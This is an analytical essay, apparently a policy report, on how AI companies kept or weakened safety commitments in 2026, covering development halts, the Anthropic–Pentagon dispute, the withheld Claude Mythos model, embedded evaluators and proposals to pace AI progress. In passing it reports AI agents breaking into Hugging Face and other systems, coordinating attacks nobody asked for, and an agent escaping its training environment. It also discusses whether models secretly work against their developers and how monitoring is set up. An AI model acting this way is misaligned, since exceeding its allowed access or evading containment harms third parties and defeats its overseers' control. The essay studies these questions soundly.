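That is a fair defence of the company's candour, but it also implies the original promise was worth less than most people had believed.

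### OpenAI reaches its own stopping point

OpenAI's promise to halt first came up in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Under its framework, OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it paused only the work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security rules.

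OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes other delays. During a hacking test, the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and judged the safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

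OpenAI did delay its best model, and it used the time to make the model safer. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran most of the tests and made the decision, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the partial pause met the wording of the promise. The two-week stop also followed an embarrassing accident, so the written policy may not have caused it. A delay of a few weeks is weak evidence that OpenAI would hold a model back for a year while a rival sold one.

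### Did rivals follow a good example?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that one company's good practice can improve the whole industry through a "race to the top", in which other companies adopt its published safety methods and match its standards to compete for staff, customers and good publicity. A safety promise would then influence other companies even when its direct value was small.

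In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) cites his experience of hiring as evidence that one company's responsible practices can influence its rivals. When candidates join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He has "sometimes" seen similar effects with customers and the media.

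The mechanism is plausible, since a few hundred researchers can matter a lot to an AI company. But the evidence comes from one observer with a stake in the matter, who doesn't name the practices or the companies in this passage. Interest in a practice also doesn't show that a company would make sacrifices to adopt it. Amodei acknowledges that the effect is strongest when Anthropic leads the industry, but that leading speeds up the race.

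There is firmer evidence that companies copied each other's written policies and reports. OpenAI notes in its 2025 framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that it drew on Meta's framework in setting criteria for which dangers to track. Anthropic claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies "within a few months" of its own, though Google DeepMind took eight months. Anthropic also reports that some companies built filters similar to its own to guard against bioweapons, which is closer to copying the safeguards themselves.

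Government pressure explains most of the twelve policies better than copying rivals does. Google DeepMind published its policy four days before the Seoul summit, and the next nine came after governments had asked for them. Companies published several of these in February 2025, just before the deadline.

OpenAI's first framework is the best evidence that Anthropic influenced its rivals, because it came only three months after Anthropic's policy and before the Seoul summit. But the British government had already asked companies to publish their safety policies ahead of the Bletchley summit. METR had introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, so the companies may have been responding to the same advice. Anthropic's founders had also worked at OpenAI, and researchers still move between the companies and take their ideas with them. Public events, such as the Hugging Face break-in in 2026, also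 matter.

Practices that no government had requested would provide better evidence. Anthropic's new reports on overall risk may qualify where they go beyond what the law requires. If rivals adopt those practices without a legal deadline, they are more likely to be following Anthropic's example. If Amodei's account is right, the companies losing the most recruits to Anthropic should also change first. Companies could test this by recording why candidates turn them down. Someone would also need to list the practices in advance and count the ones that nobody copies.

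GovAI feared that rivals would weaken their safety policies if Anthropic did, as it did in February 2026. But *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* raised that company's security standard against misuse in April, and OpenAI was still applying its rules for Critical models in August. This is reassuring about a race to the bottom. It also suggests that rivals pay less attention to Anthropic's example than Amodei thinks, although evidence from two companies over a few months can't settle the matter.

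### When promises become law

The policies' largest effect may have been on legislation. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Lawmakers found it easier to require what leading companies were already doing, much as governments in the ozone talks first proposed measures they had already adopted at home.

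California's SB 53 covers competitors that never wanted to make a voluntary safety promise, and it lets the state fine a company for ignoring the safety framework it has published. But each company still writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons. The law doesn't require anyone to stop developing or deploying a model at a particular level of danger, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is very little to a company with billions in revenue.

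Enforcement can also make companies promise less, because an ambitious promise becomes a legal risk. Anthropic now meets its statutory duties through a separate compliance document and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. It can therefore set more ambitious goals in the voluntary policy, but regulators can't enforce them as easily.

The European Union's code of practice comes closer to a promise to stop. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Companies that sign must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and go ahead only if a model meets that standard. They propose the standard themselves, but a regulator can question it, and fines under the Act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it.

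## When a company refuses and a rival can supply

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Pete Hegseth, head of the US Defense Department. Two days later Amodei refused the department's terms for using Claude, although Hegseth had told him the department had many other suppliers. In April Anthropic kept a new model from the public because of its hacking ability. OpenAI was offering something similar within weeks of each decision.

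### The terms Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department always barred using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. The department still gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

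The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. In January Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract, and at the February meeting he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

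In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepts that fully autonomous weapons may one day be vital to national defence, but argues that today's AI isn't reliable enough to run them. On surveillance, he objects that the law hasn't kept up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would therefore permit some of the surveillance that worries him most. He also offers to help the department move to another supplier.

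The department denied wanting either use. The German broadcaster DW quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to a supplier having a say. Emil Michael, the official who led the talks, said that Anthropic had expected the department to call it in real time whenever it wanted an exception to one of the limits. A military has good reason not to depend on calling a company during an operation.

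If the department really didn't want either use, Anthropic's refusal prevented nothing at the time. Its direct value would come later, if the department changed its mind or if officials defined mass surveillance more narrowly than Amodei did.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own deal with the department on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the main wording, including a passage the two sides added on 2 March. OpenAI says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. But its contract first lets the department use its models for "all lawful purposes" and then sets out the limits.

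| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No use for lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or department policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with bought data, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Company's view of how the military uses the model | None | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud, with its own filters and security-cleared staff |

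OpenAI's wording on weapons is weaker because the ban would seem to cover less if the department dropped its own rules on human control. OpenAI says such a change couldn't narrow the ban, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. But the published text gives a date for the directive on testing such weapons and not for the rules that require human control, so OpenAI's reading could be disputed.

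The two are closer on surveillance, at least since the addition of 2 March. The original text barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The addition covers bought data, which was Amodei's main example. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. The ban still applies only to deliberate surveillance, whereas Anthropic had also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

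OpenAI can probably enforce its limits better than Anthropic could. Anthropic had to rely on its contract alone, because it couldn't see what the department asked Claude or block a forbidden request. OpenAI can update its filters, end the contract after a breach, and keep its models off the onboard devices that an autonomous weapon would need. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff, though as Anthropic's chief executive he was not a neutral judge. Filters may also struggle to tell surveillance from ordinary intelligence analysis, and the public can't check what happens on classified systems.

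So the department quickly found another supplier of powerful AI for classified work. Whether it also got the two uses that Anthropic had refused depends on how certain clauses work in practice, which outsiders can't observe. Signing a replacement was quicker than switching to it, since the department allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

### The "supply-chain risk" label

The government could have just stopped buying from Anthropic, but it went further. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. In March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

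The government's case rested on a four-page memo by Michael. He argued that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He no longer trusted the company not to do this, partly because it had aired the dispute in the press and partly because one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

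Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one designation on 27 August, along with the wider bans. Anthropic had given uncontradicted evidence that it can't alter or shut down a model after delivering it, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new version first. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Lin concluded that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them. She also noted that on 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael had told Amodei in an email about a new contract, "I think we are very close here".

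On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law Lin applied concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one before the appeals court covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its use, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that its motives didn't matter. Even without a remote off switch, the company decides through training how each new version behaves, and the department can't keep using old versions forever. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions.

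The majority is right that a supplier can train its own views into a model, but every AI supplier can do that. OpenAI also runs the filters while the military uses its model, which gives it more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic ever had. The main difference was that OpenAI had accepted the department's terms. That makes the label look more like a penalty for refusing than a response to a technical danger, though the department may honestly have believed that a company that had refused once would refuse again.

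Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In the meantime, Anthropic remains shut out of the department's supply chain.

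### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it didn't plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic feared that attackers would soon have similar tools, and it wanted defenders to use them first.

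Eleven outside partners got access at the launch, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Google, which is one of Anthropic's main rivals. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source software.

OpenAI responded a week later with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work, for vetted organisations and researchers. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also describes plans to verify thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams and give them easier access to its existing models. OpenAI objected to any company deciding centrally who may defend themselves. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* describes Mythos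 as more powerful than GPT-5.4-Cyber.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was a closer match. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that its hacking ability was similar to that of Mythos. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, the programmer Simon Willison linked to the institute's results and pointed out that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already available to everyone (Willison, 2026). In May, the security expert Bruce Schneier cited an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more guidance from its user (Schneier, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*).

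The institute's tests had limits. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network that nobody was actively defending. A public model with similar ability may also be less dangerous, because it may refuse to help attackers. Two weeks before the institute's results, OpenAI had said it expected its current kind of safeguards to be enough for its next, more powerful models. Anthropic disagreed in June, saying it knew of no developer, itself included, with safeguards strong enough for a general release of models like Mythos.

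If OpenAI was right, the public got the useful parts of a comparable model and attackers got little. If Anthropic was right, its restraint kept this kind of ability from attackers for about three weeks. Which company was right depends on how often attackers get around the safeguards, which a test of ability doesn't measure.

Rivals were likely to catch up whether or not they wanted a hacking tool. The UK AI Security Institute found that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently, so a developer would have to give up much of that progress to avoid it. In February the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend. Even at the estimated pace, a rival whose models can complete tasks half as long as the leader's would reach the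 leader's current level in under five months.

### What defenders did with the time

Many partners had been using Mythos for several weeks before the announcement, so their head start over the public was longer than 23 days, perhaps about six weeks. By early June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then offered access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers.

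But somebody still has to confirm each flaw, tell the software's maintainers, and write and distribute a repair. Anthropic says this work became the bottleneck. Suppose the partners could repair 500 flaws a week. They would fix 3,000 in six weeks but need 20 weeks to fix all 10,000. If attackers got a comparable model after six weeks, it could help them find some of the remaining 7,000. Defenders also had tools besides Mythos. By mid-April, OpenAI was crediting its own security product with helping to repair more than 3,000 serious flaws.

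Even so, once defenders have repaired a flaw and people have installed the repair, it stays repaired whichever company's model an attacker uses, so this part of the benefit remains after a rival supplies a replacement. A three-week delay before another company supplied the Pentagon would have achieved much less, unless Congress had used the time to change the surveillance laws.

Anthropic has since opened access in stages. It developed public models called Fable, with safeguards that block or limit risky requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the latest Fable is the same underlying model as the latest Mythos, which only vetted organisations can use. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. This is close to the system of verified users that OpenAI favoured in April, so OpenAI may have had some influence on Anthropic.

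### What decides whether a refusal matters

A buyer usually needs only one willing supplier. If four rivals each have an independent 50% chance of accepting terms that a company has refused, the chance that at least one accepts is 94%. The buyer would be more likely than not to fail only if each rival's chance were below about 16%. One refusal achieves little in a market with several capable rivals, though a shared limit could achieve a lot. OpenAI says that several other developers generally share its red lines. If all of them had insisted on Anthropic's wording, the department would have had to accept it or do without the best American models.

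The time rivals need to catch up also matters, but mostly if someone uses it. Mythos's partners had specific work to do before similar models spread. No comparable work was under way on autonomous weapons. Amodei had offered to help the department make AI reliable enough for such weapons, but by his account the department hadn't accepted.

Buyers, including the government, don't always accept a substitute. In February Hegseth could point to many other suppliers. In April, when Anthropic had a clear lead in hacking ability, White House officials discussed working with it on Mythos. News reports cited in Lin's ruling said that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying the model. A court order had by then suspended the president's ban, but nothing required these agencies to come back. A lead gives a refusing company bargaining power, but Anthropic's lasted only about three weeks.

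Attackers need only a model good enough to find a flaw that nobody has fixed. Withholding the best model from them is therefore worth less than withholding it from a buyer who needs the best.

A public refusal can also change the terms that rivals accept. OpenAI added wording on bought data on 2 March, four days after Amodei publicly objected to the use of such data. OpenAI also asked the government to offer every company the same terms and told it that Anthropic shouldn't get the supply-chain label. A group of OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court. OpenAI might have asked for the stronger wording anyway, and it says the department agreed with the aim from the start, but the timing suggests the public argument helped.

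The effect of Anthropic's restraint on OpenAI's release of cyber models is harder to detect. OpenAI started its programme for verified defenders in February, before Anthropic announced Mythos. It expanded the programme a week after the announcement, but also began selling a comparable general model within the month.

Punishing a company that refuses can undo its influence. The dissenting appeals judge, Karen Henderson, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment. OpenAI's right to end its contract is less useful if exercising it could lose the company its other government business. The dispute may therefore have given rivals better contract terms but also more reason not to enforce them.

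### What refusing cost Anthropic

Anthropic told the court that the full set of bans could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50% to 100%. More than a hundred business customers contacted it because they were worried about the government's actions. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

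The larger figures are forecasts from a company with a legal reason to stress its losses, and the court order of 26 March prevented some of the damage. But in April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation and described the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

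Holding back Mythos probably cost Anthropic much less than the Pentagon dispute did. Anthropic committed at most $104 million in free use and donations, and it gave up whatever the public would have paid for the model. In return it got publicity and grateful partners, many of them large companies that could become paying customers. A company that cared only about profit might have made the same choice, so rivals can learn less about Anthropic's sincerity from the restriction than from the Pentagon dispute.

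An insincere company would be unlikely to refuse the Pentagon, because refusing was costly. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will turn down business to avoid taking part in something it considers wrong. It is weaker evidence that the company would stop developing AI. Stopping could cost far more, and Anthropic had just declined to promise it.

A company's losses from refusing a sale also depend on who the customer is. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The American government had no reason to punish that decision, so the company lost only the sales.

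## The promises of autumn 2026: outside evaluators and slower development

In the spring, OpenAI soon offered something close to what Anthropic had withheld from the Pentagon and the public. In the autumn, both companies promised to let outsiders inspect their work, and both called for limits on how fast the most capable models improve. Rivals can learn from inspections whether a company is keeping its other promises, but inspections don't remove any risk by themselves. Slowing down can reduce risk directly if people use the extra time to make AI safer and no rival reaches the same capabilities first.

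### From the Hugging Face attack to the White House accord

In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a security test, and Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other systems. Late that month more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports an immediate objection that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

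OpenAI announced its two-week training pause on 18 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also moving resources to safety. The pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from how well it does. OpenAI used the time to expand its monitoring, aiming to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. It estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, according to Liu (2026), in Yicai's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks*.

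On 1 September Anthropic revealed that it too had paused some work. It had stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models after the July incidents and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports.

Outsiders couldn't tell how much of this was caution. Liu quotes readers who suspected that "paused for safety" might become a flattering description of a training run that had gone badly. OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT plan by 11 September, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies.

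Amodei published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the next day. It gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement. The second is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together on attacks nobody had asked for. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

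His plan has three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Then democratic governments and companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI. Finally, the United States would seek an understanding with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever anyone else did. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Altman all supported the plan the same day, and Altman said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

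On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. That month OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. OpenAI described the pause on 30 November in an essay calling for shared limits on AI. On the same day Amodei published an essay announcing that Anthropic had delayed its next big training run.

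### Who got in, and on what terms

Anthropic announced on 15 October that the non-profit METR now had "employee-like access". Six METR staff received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, with less access than METR.

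Anthropic could keep the promise more easily than a rival could match it. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year, and some METR staff had been working at the company since 12 August, a month before Amodei made the promise.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research is examining whether OpenAI's models secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire is studying what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to inspection.

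| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, including internal tools | What OpenAI agrees each assessment needs, such as code, training data and monitoring records |
| Length | Eleven weeks for the first assessment, with a promise of continuing access | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can ask for delays |
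| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information, and METR can say whether a conclusion depends on it | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses the lack of a veto at Anthropic. But a company with broad rights to redact can remove most of the evidence, as Anthropic soon did.

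OpenAI also restricts Apollo's use of information from employees. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which is a useful protection. But limits on using what employees say could matter more than limits on documents, because people who had worked in the Soviet germ-weapons programme did far more to expose it than visiting inspectors did.

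Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise of 12 September. Many safety researchers shared this criticism, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI presented the programme as a way of meeting the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, so later phases may go further.

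The dispute sharpened in December. Apollo had expected to follow models through training, testing and use inside OpenAI, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, now said that OpenAI had interpreted the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

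If Meinke is right, a clean report would provide little assurance, because a model could learn to deceive its developers in a part of training that Apollo never saw. The public knows about the disagreement partly because Apollo insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work. Transluce also published its terms in advance, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Much less is public about evaluators at Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Hassabis and Musk had backed Amodei's plan, but that doesn't give evaluators any access. When one careless developer can cause the harm, checks at Anthropic and OpenAI don't reduce the risk from the other companies.

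### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published its first results on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure comes from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

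METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the 0.9 increase, AI's help alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which are easier to measure than most of what researchers do. METR found a smaller increase, 1.4 times, when it included models from every developer. Anthropic may have understated its earlier results, or it may tune its models to such tests less than other companies do.

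The size of the increase affects Anthropic's safety policy because a rough doubling of the pace of AI progress is one of the thresholds for its remaining promises to delay. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research much faster, though less than twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a fuller, private version. Its central estimate there was just under a doubling, and it said it might plausibly have passed that threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

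In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this, which is good evidence that METR can disagree with the company in public.

Readers can't check the reasoning, however. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible safety reason, but a company protecting its commercial secrets would do the same. The public has to rely on METR's word that the hidden evidence supports its conclusions.

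Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates from METR's figures that AI could be building its successors without human help in less than a year. He calls the extrapolation naive, and the wide range of METR's estimates is a good reason not to rely on it. Even so, METR's results support Amodei's first reason for slowing down better than Anthropic's own statements could.

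### What evaluators can and can't check

An evaluator with an employee's access can check some promises well. They could use computing records to check whether Anthropic had started a training run before the date it gave, and usage logs to check whether researchers were using a new model during a waiting period. These promises are much easier to verify than the purpose of a biology laboratory, because nearly all the work is recorded on the company's own computers. To cheat, a company would have to hide those records or use computers the evaluators didn't know about.

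Evaluators have more trouble checking promises that depend on judgement. METR and Anthropic looked at much of the same evidence about the speed of research, and both were still unsure what it meant. An evaluator can report that a company followed its safety tests but may not know whether the tests are good enough.

The reports are also slow. METR started work at Anthropic in August and published in November. If a breach happened in the first week, rivals relying on such a report would learn of it about 12 weeks later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two AI companies, slow detection makes cheating more attractive. Quick public notice of any breach would reassure rivals more than a longer report would.

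*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many friends at AI companies to be independent of them. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. METR takes no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models for the work, which removes one conflict of interest but leaves the social ties.

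Gyges's more important objection is that embedded evaluators have little power. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors have legal authority and banks can't remove them. Anthropic could end METR's access at any time. METR's departure would be public and embarrassing, so the arrangement has some force, but METR can only report a danger, not order anyone to stop.

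### Two weeks at Anthropic, sixty days in law

Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its safeguards weren't ready by January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026).

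Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let an agency extend the period.

A 14-day wait delays progress by less than 14 days, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose, as an invented example, that each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last one. In 14 days with the old model, researchers do what would have taken 9.3 days with the new one. They lose 4.7 days per wait, or 28 days over six generations of models.

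In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) gets 84 days from the same six generations because he generously assumes that no progress happens while Anthropic waits. He still considers that far too little. He earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 is closer.

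Two more detailed estimates come from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days' delay to dangerous capabilities | |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 2 weeks' delay to fully automated AI research, 4 weeks' to automating nearly all office work | 37 days' delay to superintelligence |
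| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days for Lifland) | 2 months' and 3.5–5 months' delay to the same milestones | 126 days' delay |

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the figure for the six-week delay is slightly too low. The figure is small because the company's other research continues in the meantime. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same model, so the two sets of similar estimates don't independently confirm each other. The model also relies on a guess about how much AI will speed up research, which nobody has observed at that level.

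Even the longer wait would be much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei argues could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose one extra year of safety research would lower the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10% at a steady rate. Thirty-seven days would then lower it by about one percentage point. That would be a large benefit for so short a delay, but it assumes that no other developer arrives first.

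The date when a dangerous ability first exists depends on the fastest developer. If OpenAI is two weeks behind Anthropic and doesn't slow down, a 37-day delay at Anthropic postpones that date by only two weeks. If OpenAI is level with Anthropic, the delay doesn't postpone it at all, though Anthropic may still use the extra time to make its own model safer.

Anthropic may not have given up much either. Its share price was up about 8% in early trading on 30 November (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). One morning's trading is weak evidence about a delay's long-term cost, and investors may have been reacting to something else. But if customers and investors reward such announcements, rivals can't take them as proof that a company is willing to make sacrifices.

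### OpenAI's limit without a number

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes that developers agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. OpenAI says it would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control.

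OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N words that actually came next, then

Perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N]

A model that gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the measure a week before the essay and published the company's scores.

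A single number would give developers the kind of definite target that helped the groups in the Vienna experiment. But perplexity depends on the test text and on how the model splits words into pieces, so companies would need to agree on a common test. Perplexity also doesn't measure danger, because further training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

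The proposal leaves out the terms that would make it binding. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. OpenAI says only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the essay a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

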